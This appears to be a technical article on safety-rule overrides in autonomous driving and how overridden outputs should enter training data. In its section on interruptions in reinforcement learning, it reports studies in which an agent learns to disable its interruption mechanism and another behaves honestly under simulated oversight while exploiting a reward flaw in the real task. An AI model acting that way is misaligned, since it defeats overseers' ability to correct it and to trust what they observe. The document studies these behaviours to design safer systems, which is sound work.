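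Waymo relies on the AI-based validation layer described earlier. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", which is a reason to have such a check however good the driving model is. Waymo calls the layer independent and separate, but its 2025 post describes a decoder in the underlying foundation model that generates both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. Waymo also writes in the post that the model's explicit representations, such as objects and road layouts, make the safety checks possible. These descriptions can both be true if the layer makes its own decision from partly shared information. In that case, the check could also miss an object that is absent from the shared representation.

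These company accounts show that such layers exist and roughly where they sit in the system. None gives an override rate or a rate of mistaken interventions, so they don't show how well the layers work.

### When the rule is wrong

Hand-written rules have two advantages over a second neural network. Engineers can read them to find out why the car stopped, then change the condition if it was a bad one. Rules also don't change with the training data. For example, retraining a detector on a thousand false labels changes the detector but not the minimum following distance.

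A fixed rule can still produce errors. The CES report gives the example of a car with three kinds of sensor that brakes whenever any one of them detects a hazard. If each sensor triggers needless braking once in 1,000 hours, and the false alarms happen at different times, the car brakes needlessly about three times in 1,000 hours. Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most of these false alarms, but the car would then ignore a real hazard that only one sensor had detected. A simple majority vote also can't settle a question that isn't yes or no, such as how far to steer around a cyclist.

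Xi and colleagues provide an exact way to count the cost of misfires. Take all the cases in which a model gives a certain answer. Let P be the share of them that are correct (the model's precision) and s the share that a detection rule rejects. Let c be the rule's confidence, meaning the share of its rejections that are justified, and R the model's recall for that answer. Applying the rule lowers the recall by

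(1 − c) s R / P.

The formula gives the loss as the number of answers the rule wrongly rejects, (1 − c)sN out of N, divided by the number of cases in the data for which the answer is true, NP/R.

In an invented example, a detector reports "no red light" 10,000 times and is wrong 200 times. A rule rejects 200 of the 10,000 reports, of which 120 had missed a red light and 80 were correct, so the rule's confidence is 0.6. If the detector's precision and recall for "no red light" were both 98% before the rule was applied, rejecting the 80 correct reports lowers recall by 0.8 percentage points and causes 80 needless stops. Most developers would accept that in exchange for catching 120 missed red lights.

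If the detector improves, a larger share of the rule's overrides will be wrong, even though the rule hasn't changed. Suppose a new version makes only 20 mistakes in 10,000 reports, and the rule catches 12 of them, the same proportion as before. The rule's own mistakes depend on the traffic, so it still rejects 80 correct reports. Its confidence is now 12 out of 92, or 13%. A developer who treats every override as proof of an error would be wrong 87% of the time, up from 40% with the old detector.

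Rules also miss cases that their writers didn't anticipate and cases that leave no trace a rule could use. Kimbrell and colleagues' rules would help no more than the radar rule at an empty junction. When a rule doesn't intervene, that is only weak evidence that the proposed output was correct.

Even an ideal rule can give the wrong answer if its input is wrong. In the following-distance example, a car 30 metres behind another at the same speed satisfies the 26-metre minimum. But if the perception system reports the front car's speed as 15 metres per second when it is actually 10, the correct minimum is about 34 metres, and the rule fails to make the car brake when it should. The rules in the Dallas study have the same weakness because, although they don't use the network's reading of the light, they take everything else from the learned components, including the positions and behaviour of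 the other cars. Heavy rain that blurs the signal may also blur the cross traffic.

For the same reason, a layer can start to behave differently without being edited. In the case of Waymo's school-bus recall, an older feature went wrong after a change to the software's predictions. The recall filing doesn't establish that the feature was hand-written, but a hand-written rule that relies on learned predictions could fail in the same way.

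Developers can reduce the problem by giving the rule a different sensor, as with radar at the junction, or a separate perception system, as NVIDIA's parallel stack appears to do. They also have to decide which anomalies require a response. NVIDIA is exploring learned models that predict whether a perception failure is dangerous enough to require fail-safe behaviour. These models would probably prevent some needless stops, but the trigger would then be a learned component too, and it could make errors of its own.

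### How a good car can hide a bad detector

The better a rule-based layer works, the less the vehicle's behaviour shows about the component underneath. Kimbrell and colleagues measured a detector alone and in a hybrid with rules. With 200 vehicles, the detector alone was right in 76% of frames in Town 1, 51% in Town 2 and 26% in Town 3, while the hybrid scored 84%, 84% and 81%. An engineer who saw only the hybrid scores would have no reason to suspect that the detector was wrong in about three-quarters of frames in Town 3. The results demonstrate masking but not a decline over time, because they compare different towns rather than successive releases.

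A short calculation shows how a decline could stay hidden. Let k be the share of junctions where a rule applies and decides the outcome, r the rule's error rate there, and e the detector's error rate at the other junctions. The error rate of the whole car is

E = k r + (1 − k) e.

This formula leaves out the detector's errors at junctions that the rule covers. Suppose the rule covers 90% of junctions and is wrong at 1% of those. If the detector's error rate rises elevenfold over ten retrainings, from 2% to 22%, as in the worst case of the earlier table, and does so equally at covered and uncovered junctions, the error rate of the whole car rises less than threefold, from 1.1% to 3.1%. Better brakes or a smoother planner, introduced in the same releases, could easily keep this smaller rise from showing up in accident counts.

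Common safety measures make this oversight more likely. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) describe mean time between failures as a key benchmark for comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, based on how often each causes accidents or harm. A missed red light that ends in a safe stop doesn't count as a failure on this measure. Similarly, Waymo believes human supervision can "unconsciously smooth over" situations that a car has to face once it drives alone. A rule-based layer, which runs on every trip, can smooth over a detector's errors in the same way.

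Masking lasts only while the rule applies. If the company in the example extended its service to quiet suburbs, where there is enough cross traffic for the rule to apply at only 30% of junctions, the car's error rate would be 1.7% with the original detector and 15.7% with the detector after ten retrainings.

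## Leaving overridden decisions out of training

An override suggests that something is wrong with the proposed output, but it often doesn't supply the right one. The simplest response is *exclusion*, in which developers leave overridden outputs out of the training data. Because nobody has to know the right output, exclusion needs no annotator and works for vetoes and fallbacks as well as for perception corrections.

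### A thousand rainy passes

Suppose a fleet's cars pass through junctions in the rain 1,000 times, and the light is red on 500 of those passes. The detector misses 100 of the red lights and identifies every green light correctly. The radar rule catches 90 of the misses. It also stops the car needlessly at 25 green lights, for example because a slow lorry is still clearing the junction.

| | Passes | Detector's output | Overridden | Left after exclusion |
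|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, detected | 400 | Red light | 0 | 400 |
| Red, missed | 100 | No red light | 90 | 10 |
| Green | 500 | No red light | 25 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 115 | 885 |

If developers use the detector's own outputs as labels, 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. Excluding the overridden decisions leaves 885 cases, of which 10, or about 1.1%, have wrong labels. The 25 needless stops do little harm, because each one removes a correct green-light label but adds no false one. Exclusion is also more selective than the remedy in the hospital simulation, which discarded every predicted positive.

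In the small model, leaving overridden decisions out of training lowers p, the chance that an error becomes a label, from 1 to 0.1. With no independent labels and b at 2%, the error rate then settles at about 2.2% instead of rising with every release.

That calculation assumes that b stays the same, which is doubtful. Exclusion removes 90 of the 100 cases most useful for training the detector, and the remaining 10 are all labelled "no red light", so the next version gets no correct example of the kind of red light that the old one missed. Half of the lights were red, but only 400 of the 885 remaining labels, about 45%, mark a red light. The next version may still improve by learning from the 400 red lights that the old detector recognised in the rain. If it doesn't, b in the rain stays at 10%, and the error rate settles at about 11%.

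If a better rule caught all 100 misses, exclusion would remove every wrong label from the training data, along with every image of the lights that the detector misses. This would end the error feedback loop, but the detector could keep the same weakness from one release to the next.

Leaving overridden decisions out of training does make the weakness easier to repair. Suppose an annotator correctly labels 20 more images of red lights that the detector would miss. False labels for such images would outnumber correct ones by five to one if the overridden decisions were kept, but excluding them would leave two correct labels for every false one.

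### Interruptions in reinforcement learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) presents a theory of how overrides affect reinforcement learning. Its first example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. Similarly, a planner rewarded for quick trips might learn to avoid a junction where a rule keeps stopping it.

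Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. They describe an interruption as a temporary change of policy, where a policy gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. Let π be the learner's own policy and π_INT the policy that replaces it. I(s) is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the probability that the system then obeys. The probability that the system executes action a is

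θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s).

At the rainy junction, π proposes to drive on, π_INT always stops, and I(s) is 1 when the radar finds cross traffic.

Two standard algorithms respond differently to such interruptions. Both Q-learning and Sarsa keep a table of values Q(s, a), each of which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Suppose that the action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′. Q-learning moves the table entry toward

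r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

while Sarsa moves it toward

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the system actually takes next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a planner's best action at a junction has a value of 10, but a rule replaces it half the time with a stop worth 4. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and no reward on the way there, Q-learning values the approach to the junction at 9, because it uses the best next action whether or not the rule allows it. Sarsa uses the executed action, so its target is 9 on half the trips and 3.6 on the rest, an average of 6.3. If a detour is worth 7, only the planner trained with Sarsa takes it.

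Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also fix Sarsa with a small change, drawing the next action a′ in its update from the learner's own policy instead of using the executed action.

The result depends on accurate records of who did what. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two learning programs in a simple grid. On the way to its goal, the agent had to cross a cell that stopped it half the time, unless it first took a longer path to a button that disabled the interruption. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored it, but only because the researchers had changed the code to update the value of the executed action instead of the proposed one. A driving log must also record the executed action. If a rule stops the car and the software credits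 the safe result to its own proposal to drive on, the value it assigns to driving on rises.

### Why the learner has to see what happens without the rule

Q-learning is only guaranteed to find the right values if the system keeps trying every action in every situation. If a rule stops the car whenever there is cross traffic, the table entry for driving on in cross traffic never changes from its starting value. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that random exploration doesn't guarantee that every action gets tried, because overrides can block the random actions too.

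Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1 and let it rise slowly. In one of their schedules, θ is 1 − c′/√n on the nth visit to a situation, with c′ no greater than 1. If c′ is 1, the system ignores one interruption in 10 around the 100th visit and one in 100 around the 10,000th, for a total of about 200 ignored interruptions in the first 10,000 visits. This would be acceptable in a simulator, but on a public road it would mean deliberately letting cars run red lights.

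A learner that ignores overrides also keeps proposing the actions that trigger them. In an experiment by Langlois and Everitt, an agent could perform a task honestly for a reward of 2 or exploit a flaw in the reward for 3, but a supervisor aborted the task, with a penalty of 3, if a simulation of the agent showed it exploiting the flaw. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught, as did Virtual Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that also ignores overrides. An evolutionary method, which considers only the total reward, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say the agents that got caught are arguably preferable, because they make the faulty reward obvious. By the same reasoning, a planner that still proposes to run red lights is safer than one that has learned to avoid triggering the rule that overrides it, provided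 somebody looks at the overrides.

A planner shouldn't ignore a change to its actions when the change comes from a lasting condition of the vehicle. If a car's brakes are worn, for example, its planner shouldn't learn as though they were new. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, the agent could earn 5 points by drinking whisky, but 90% of its moves then became random and it had trouble reaching a larger reward. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning calculates the value of the best route as if the agent could still follow it.

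### Two cars that learn from each other

Protecting each learner from its own interruptions is not enough when several learn at once. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind, which cannot pass. Each car receives a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car in front.

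Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car can therefore travel faster by following too closely, and the time it gains outweighs the small penalty. When snow falls and Adam needs to slow down, he can't safely. Bob never interrupted his own car, so an algorithm that protected it only from Bob's interruptions would have made no difference.

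Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions because they change the results of its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two learners each choose 0 or 1 and both earn a point if their choices match. Suppose that the second learner currently prefers 1 and picks at random with probability ε, and that interruptions force it to choose 1 with probability θ. If the first learner chooses 0, it earns a point with probability

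(ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε at 0.2, that probability is 10% without interruptions and 1% when θ is 0.9. The first learner observes only its own choice and reward, so its estimate of the value of choosing 0 falls. Learners that observe everyone's actions avoid this problem because they can attribute the result to the other learner's choice, but they need far larger tables.

For learners that observe only their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose pruning, which deletes every time step in which any learner was interrupted. Each learner trains on the remaining steps. The researchers prove that, with pruning, what each learner learns from a given experience no longer depends on the interruptions. The proof assumes that every learner receives a signal after each step indicating whether any learner was interrupted.

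A company can provide this signal within its own fleet by marking overrides in the logs and matching the logs of cars that were near each other. It can't do this for other traffic, because a robotaxi following a private car can't detect whether the driver or the car's software braked.

### From rewards to labels

Some of this theory carries over to a detector or planner that developers retrain on labelled logs. The log has to record proposed and executed outputs separately and mark every override so that developers can exclude those cases. An override in one car may also affect the training data from the car behind it. If the rule brakes hard for no reason and the following car brakes too, the second car's log has no override to mark, so an imitation pipeline could store its braking as an example of good driving.

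Imitation learning uses the recorded action as the label, so it matters a great deal whether a person, a rule or an earlier version of the planner chose it. Q-learning does not depend on who chose the action, because the action determines which table entry changes and the reward comes from outside the learner.

The exploration condition still applies to the planner's decisions, because an override prevents the system from observing the outcome of the proposed action. The condition matters less for perception, because the colour of a traffic light can still be observed even if a rule overrides the detector every time.

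The proofs apply to small tables of situations and actions, and they assume the learner can always get back from any situation to any other. Driving systems that use neural networks don't fit the first condition, and a crash violates the second. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into, and suggest training it more often on experiences from long after the last interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe as easily as Sarsa.

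### When the missing cases are not a random sample

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories can introduce a new bias, while El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that their pruning does not. The two claims are compatible because they concern different deletions.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, the short post cited in the footnote, gives a counterexample. An agent chooses between action b, worth 1/2 on average, and action a, worth 1/3 (leaving out the discount factor). Action a sometimes leads to a state in which an operator always interrupts. If the developers delete every episode that contains an interruption, only the good results of a remain, and its estimated value doubles to 2/3. The agent then prefers a, even though a is worse and leads to more interruptions.

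El Mhamdi and colleagues delete only the interrupted step and keep the one that led to it, so the training data still show that an action can end in a bad state. In their model, an interruption depends on the current situation and not on what happens next. Their appendix shows that the bias returns if this condition fails. If interruptions occur only on the way into one state, and the software removes all of those steps, the learner treats that state as impossible to reach.

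For a detector, the corresponding condition is that the rule must be equally likely to intervene on images that look alike, whatever the true colour of the light. The radar rule violates this because cross traffic usually moves when the light is red. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images are so blurred that red and green look the same, and 100 of these show each colour. The detector reports "no red light" for all 200, and the rule overrides it on 90 of the reds and 5 of the greens. Excluding the overridden images leaves 10 reds and 95 greens. Even if annotators label all of these correctly, training pulls the detector's probability of a red light in a blurred image toward about 10%, when it should be 50%. A planner that receives the lower probability may drive on when the correct one would have given it good reason to slow down.

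Leaving out overridden cases can distort tests as well. The detector misses 10 of 410 red lights (2.4%) in the 885 cases that remain, but 20% of the red lights in all 1,000 cases. Developers who leave overridden cases out of training should therefore keep them in the test data, with independent labels.

The 10 errors that the rule didn't catch aren't a random sample either. If the rule missed them because there was no cross traffic, they all come from quiet junctions. A network trained on them might learn that a blurred signal above an empty junction means "no red light", and it would be most likely to repeat the error where the rule wouldn't stop the car.

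### The seconds before an override

Counting one label per pass understates the number of false labels, because the error usually begins before the rule acts. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the detector misses the red light for two seconds before the rule triggers braking. Each caught miss then leaves 20 earlier frames labelled "no red light". Over 90 misses, that makes 1,800 false labels, and excluding only the moment of the override removes none of them.

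Developers can remove a window of time before each override from the training data, but they have to decide how long it should be. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses recordings of takeovers by human drivers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, which run from 30 seconds before each takeover to 30 seconds after it. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the problems in its raw logs and lane changes for 33.5%. A missed exit can result from a choice of lane well before the driver takes over, so a two-second window would often be too short. But removing 30 seconds before each of the 115 overrides in the rain would discard 34,500 frames, only about 5% of which have the false labels just counted.

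*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that imitation methods need a carefully tuned setting to decide which of a robot's actions will lead to an intervention. This is harder when a person intervenes than when a rule triggers the intervention. Engineers can rerun a rule on the log and see exactly when its condition was first met, but a driver may hesitate or take over because the ride is uncomfortable. *Q-OIL* (2026) says that learning from such corrections requires accurate models of when and how people intervene.

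Whether to remove these seconds also depends on the training method. Imitation learning would treat the bad decisions in them as correct, so removing them makes sense. But if the method learns from results, these seconds show that the decisions led to trouble. Deleting them would repeat the mistake in the counterexample, where the risky action looked good because its bad results were missing from the data.

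Some pipelines select frames by their content as well as their timing. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a training method for end-to-end driving, keeps frames from before a collision only if the other road user involved is visible to the camera. This exclusion is sensible, because a planner trained to brake for a car it can't see may learn to associate braking with something irrelevant in the image. The method also discards recordings from after a takeover if the average and final speeds are both below 0.3 metres per second, to remove cases where the car was stuck. But if a driver takes over to keep the car from setting off past a stopped school bus, the recording could meet the same condition, and the filter would then delete a correct decision to remain stopped.

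### Weighting and checking the excluded cases

Developers don't have to choose between keeping a case and deleting it. They can multiply its loss by a weight w, so that it counts for less in training. If they give the 115 overridden passes the weight w and all others a weight of 1, the effective share of false labels is

(10 + 90w) / (885 + 115w).

This is 1.1% when w is 0 (plain exclusion), 2.1% when w is 0.1, and 10% when w is 1. With the detector's own labels, any positive weight makes the data worse. A reduced weight is more useful when developers don't know which cases are wrong, as in the seconds before a takeover.

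Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, used weights in this way for robots that handle objects under human supervision. They sorted the data into human demonstrations, the robot's own actions, human interventions, and the robot's actions just before an intervention. They gave interventions a high weight and aimed to minimise the effect of the actions just before them. The robots' success rates beat those of the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. These results support the weighting scheme as a whole but don't isolate the benefit of discounting the actions before an intervention. A person also watched the robot continuously, which doesn't happen in a driverless car.

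A more drastic form of exclusion is to discard everything the robot did by itself. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes a method called HG-DAgger that does this, training only on the moments when a person is in control. This would break the loop completely, because none of the robot's outputs could become labels, but it also discards all of the robot's good decisions. The paper's own method keeps both kinds of data and gives more weight to the interventions.

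Weights can also compensate for selection bias. Only one in ten of the missed red lights remains after exclusion, so a developer could count each remaining one ten times. This restores the original balance of red and green only if the remaining cases are labeled correctly. If they still have the detector's labels, the 10 false labels count as 100, as many as before exclusion. Weighting also can't compensate when exclusion removes every case of a certain kind, such as all the missed red lights at busy junctions, because none remain to be weighted.

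Getting independent labels for the excluded cases avoids these difficulties. *TakeAD* (2025) does something similar for planning. In its simulator, a rule-based expert with perfect perception runs alongside the learned planner and takes over when it detects abnormal driving or a risk of collision. This provides examples of good driving in the situations that exclusion would drop. A real car has no expert with perfect perception, but annotators can often read the light from other frames.

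If annotators label all 115 overridden passes correctly, the developer has 1,000 cases again, with 10 wrong labels. The share of wrong labels barely changes, from 1.1% to 1%, but the data again includes the 90 red lights most useful for training the detector. The remaining 10 errors are harder to find because they are spread among 485 cases in which the detector reported no red light and nothing intervened. An annotator would have to check nearly 50 of those cases for each error found, compared with fewer than two of the overridden ones. Annotators with time to check 300 images could cover every overridden case and a random 185 of the 485, and would find about four of the 10 errors. If all four came from quiet junctions, the developer would know to look there for the rest.

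## Learning from the correction instead of discarding it

Excluding overridden mistakes keeps them out of the labels, but it also discards the cases most useful for training the detector. Developers can instead give the rejected proposal a low score in reinforcement learning, or train on the corrected answer in supervised learning. They can also use an override as a prompt to look for better data elsewhere. Each method relies to some extent on the rule or person that made the correction.

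### Four ways to record a corrected action

In *reinforcement learning* with a safety check, the check inspects every action before the system executes it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe what the learner can record when the check steps in. Let s be the situation, a the proposed action, ã the executed action, s′ the next situation and r(s, ã) the reward for what actually happened. The learner trains on a *learning tuple*, which combines a situation, an action, the next situation and a reward. There are four options:

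- The *naive* tuple, (s, a, s′, r(s, ã)), pairs the proposed action with the reward for the executed one.
- The *adaption penalty* tuple, (s, a, s′, r(s, ã) − λ), does the same but subtracts a penalty λ whenever the check rejects the proposal.
- The *safe action* tuple, (s, ã, s′, r(s, ã)), pairs the executed action with its own reward and leaves out the proposal.
- *Both* means that the learner trains on the adaption penalty tuple and the safe action tuple after each rejection.

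Suppose that a planner approaches junctions with a wet lens and can't see whether there is cross traffic, which is present half the time. The radar rule always detects it and stops the car. Crossing safely earns 10 points, stopping earns 4, and a collision would cost 1,000. Without the rule, driving on would be worth (10 − 1,000)/2, or −495 points on average. With the rule in place and a penalty of 10, the planner learns these values:

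| Tuple | Driving on | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 7 | 4 |
| Adaption penalty | 2 | 4 |
| Safe action | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

When the planner proposes to drive on and the rule stops the car, the naive tuple credits the 4 points for the safe stop to driving on. Averaging these with the 10 points from clear junctions gives driving on a value of 7, so the planner ranks it above stopping. That is the correct value of *proposing* to drive on while the rule is working, and Krasowski and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that Q-learning needs no changes to use this tuple. But 7 is badly wrong as the value of actually driving on.

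The safe action tuple assigns the reward to the right action, yet it gives the worst result here. Rewards from the stops are now credited to stopping, so the value of driving on comes only from trips on which the junction was clear. Exclusion can cause the same selection bias, which arises because the rule uses information that the planner lacks. The penalty avoids this bias by counting against the rejected proposal even though it was never executed. In this example, any penalty above 6 makes stopping the better choice.

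### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested these ideas on two control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

They also compared three kinds of safety layer. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, chosen at random in the main tests. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal, much as a driving rule might cut a proposed speed of 15 metres per second to 13, the highest safe value. *Action masking* lets the learner choose only among actions that the check has found safe. A rule that stops the car whatever the planner proposed is a form of replacement.

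In the quadrotor results, averaged over the five algorithms, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. It also outperformed the average of the learners trained without a safety layer. A constant penalty was enough. The safe action tuple, alone or combined with the penalty, helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement.

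Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes the action more, so the learner trains on actions it would rarely have chosen. The effect was prominent with PPO, which is designed to train on data from its current policy. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and the safe action tuple only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's actions.

None of these results come from driving. The learners observed the full state of a simple system, and the safety check never passed an unsafe action, though it might reject a safe one. A radar rule that fails to catch 10 in 100 missed red lights gives no such guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues point out that waiting at a red light and moving off promptly at a green one is more complex than the safety requirements in most of this research.

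They also warn that a penalty can fail if the learner avoids it without doing the task properly. In driving, a rule that causes needless stops adds to this risk. A planner that loses points whenever a slow lorry triggers the rule may start avoiding junctions with many lorries, like the warehouse robot that learned to stay indoors.

### Relabelling the thousand rainy passes

For a detector, the corresponding remedy is *relabelling*, which keeps the overridden case in the training data and gives it the corrected answer. Suppose a developer applies this to the 1,000 rainy passes by treating every stop the rule caused as evidence of a red light. Some of these labels will be wrong, because the rule detected only cross traffic.

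| Treatment of overridden cases | Cases kept | Wrong labels | Missed red lights now labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the detector's output | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Exclude | 885 | 10 | 0 |
| Relabel as red | 1,000 | 35 | 90 |

The 35 wrong labels are the 10 red lights that both the detector and the rule missed and the 25 green lights where the rule stopped the car. Relabelling leaves a higher share of wrong labels than exclusion does (3.5% against 1.1%), but it turns 90 of the detector's 100 errors into correct examples.

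The benefit is clearest in the 200 blurred images, where the rule intervened on 90 of the 100 reds and 5 of the 100 greens. After relabelling, 95 of the 200 images are labelled "red light", so training moves the detector's probability of a red light towards 47.5%, close to the correct 50%. If the developer instead excludes the overridden images and keeps the detector's own labels for the rest, all the remaining images are labelled "no red light", and training moves the probability towards zero.

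A general condition follows from the same reasoning. Take a group of images that look alike to the detector, which reports no red light in any of them. Let m be the share that really show a red light, h the share of those that the rule catches, and f the share of the others on which it misfires. Relabelling teaches the detector a probability of

h m + f (1 − m).

Exclusion with the detector's own labels teaches a probability of zero, which is wrong by m. Relabelling comes closer to the truth when

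f (1 − m) < (2 − h) m.

With m at 50% and h at 90%, this is true however often the rule misfires. If only 1% of the images show a red light, f has to be below about 1.1% for it to hold. With a rule that misfires on 5% of the other images, the model would learn a probability of nearly 6% instead of 1%. A rule for rare hazards therefore must almost never misfire, unless the developer thinks a missed hazard is so much worse than a needless stop that the exaggeration is acceptable.

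Relabelling also becomes less useful as the detector improves. In the earlier example of a better detector, only 12 of the rule's 92 overrides were justified, so relabelling all 92 would add 80 false labels and 12 correct ones. At that point an annotator should check each override before it becomes a label.

### How a faulty rule becomes part of the network

A rule's false labels follow a pattern because the rule misfires under particular conditions. Of the 25 needless stops, 20 happened at green lights that were clearly visible to the camera. If a slow lorry was still clearing the junction in all 20 cases, and the car met that combination of clear green light and lorry 32 times in total, relabelling would mark 62.5% of those cases "red light". A network that follows the majority could then learn to report a red light whenever there is a lorry in the junction.

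The next version might then report red on all 32 passes, including the 12 where the rule had let the car through. The planner proposes to stop each time, so the rule has nothing to override, and the log shows 32 undisputed red lights. If the pipeline accepts undisputed outputs as labels, the number of false labels grows from 20 to 32. Correcting the rule now won't fix the detector, because the rule can only stop the car, not make it go. The error is now in the network's parameters instead of a condition in the code that engineers could read and edit.

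Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Mistakes*, provide a clear example of a planner learning the weakness of a rule. Their method, LfM, is well suited to vetoes. The planner drives in simulation, and the method collects the scenes from drives that end in failure. In each scene, rules test a set of candidate trajectories against the recorded movements of other road users and sort them into valid and invalid ones. Training then raises the total probability of the valid ones by minimising

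−ln Σ p(τ), summed over all valid trajectories τ.

Suppose a planner gives a probability of 0.7 to driving on, 0.2 to stopping at the line and 0.1 to creeping forward for a better view. If only the last two are valid, the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. Training lowers the probability of driving on, and nobody has to decide whether stopping or creeping is better.

Arasteh and colleagues tried two definitions of "invalid" on InD, a set of drone recordings from four junctions. One covered only collisions, while the other also covered getting stuck, defined as moving less than a metre after two seconds at a standstill with a clear road ahead.

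| Planner on InD | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning only | 58.5% | 38% |
| LfM, collisions invalid | 65.3% | 25.3% |
| LfM, collisions and getting stuck invalid | 87% | 10% |

With the collision rule alone, the planner tended to stop in a safe place and stay there until the simulation ended. This even caused collisions, because the simulated traffic followed recorded paths and drove into the stationary car. The rule was correct about every collision it flagged, but the planner learned to stay stopped because the rule left out part of what good driving requires. Adding a second rule removed most of the problem.

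The gains depended on training in scenes that the planner's own mistakes had produced. When the group applied the same loss only to the original human recordings, the improvement over plain imitation was not statistically significant. On Motional's nuPlan dataset, the version with both rules raised the overall score from 0.37 to 0.67 and the share of scenarios without an at-fault collision from 61% to 81%. A simple hand-written planner still scored higher overall, at 0.70.

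A learner can also inherit a limitation from a rule-based teacher. In *DeFIX*, Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues (2022) trained an imitation agent in the CARLA simulator on labels from CARLA's autopilot, a rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's ground truth. The autopilot couldn't get past vehicles stuck in the road, and neither could the imitation agent. Both completed 75.4% of the distance on the long routes. Two rounds of DAgger barely changed the agent's figure, since the new labels came from the same autopilot.

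To fix the problem, the group rebuilt one of the failed scenes and trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent in it. The agent received rewards for progress and appropriate braking, and penalties for collisions and long standstills, so it could learn to overtake without a corrected label. A classifier then selected which agent drove at each moment. The combined system got past the stuck vehicles in all six such scenes, and completion of the long routes rose to 89.6%.

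The driving score, which also accounts for traffic violations and collisions, improved less, from 33.2 to 39.4, and stayed below the autopilot's 48.6. Training and testing took place in the same simulated town, so the results are weak evidence of performance on other roads. The group added a specialist instead of retraining the original agent, so that agent still has its weakness, and the old error returns if the classifier fails to recognise a stuck vehicle.

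### Correcting the decisions before a failure

Training on a late correction can teach a planner the wrong behaviour. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 metres per second and a safety driver takes over 15 metres from the line. To stop in time, the driver has to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. Braking from 40 metres would have required only 2.8. A pipeline that trains only on the takeover teaches the planner to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have braked gently much earlier.

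*Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), which has the same main title as the earlier paper, proposed R2LPL, a method that looks for the earlier decision that led to a failure. The planner drives through simulated scenarios, and software flags collisions, departures from the road, near misses and disagreements with the recorded human driver's actions. For a collision or road departure, R2LPL goes back through the preceding four seconds and looks for a better action at each step.

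The planner chooses from a library of 4,096 possible trajectories. At each step, the software scores up to 1,024 of them on safety, progress, comfort, and whether they stay on the drivable area and follow the route. It discards the step as unrecoverable only if none of them is acceptable.

The human recording also contributes to the label, but its weight depends on how far the simulated car has strayed from it. When the car is very close to the human's position, direction and speed, agreement with the human makes up 80% of the target score. This share drops to 5% at a moderate distance and to zero when the car is far away, because the human's path may no longer be possible from there. The planner then trains on the new labels and a limited number of corrections saved from earlier rounds.

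Gong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of nuPlan scenarios, with other vehicles following their recorded paths. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test set | Scenarios | Before | After five rounds | Replay of the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 1,118 | 75.4 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| Test14-hard | 272 | 60.7 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| Test14-random | 261 | 70.7 | 92.3 | 94.0 |

These gains are large, but the planner trained on the same scenarios it was later scored on. The results therefore show that the method can fix known failures, but they are much weaker evidence that it prevents similar ones elsewhere. The score on the hard set also rose, from 65.3 to 78.4, in tests where other vehicles reacted to the car, which suggests some broader learning because they had not reacted during training.

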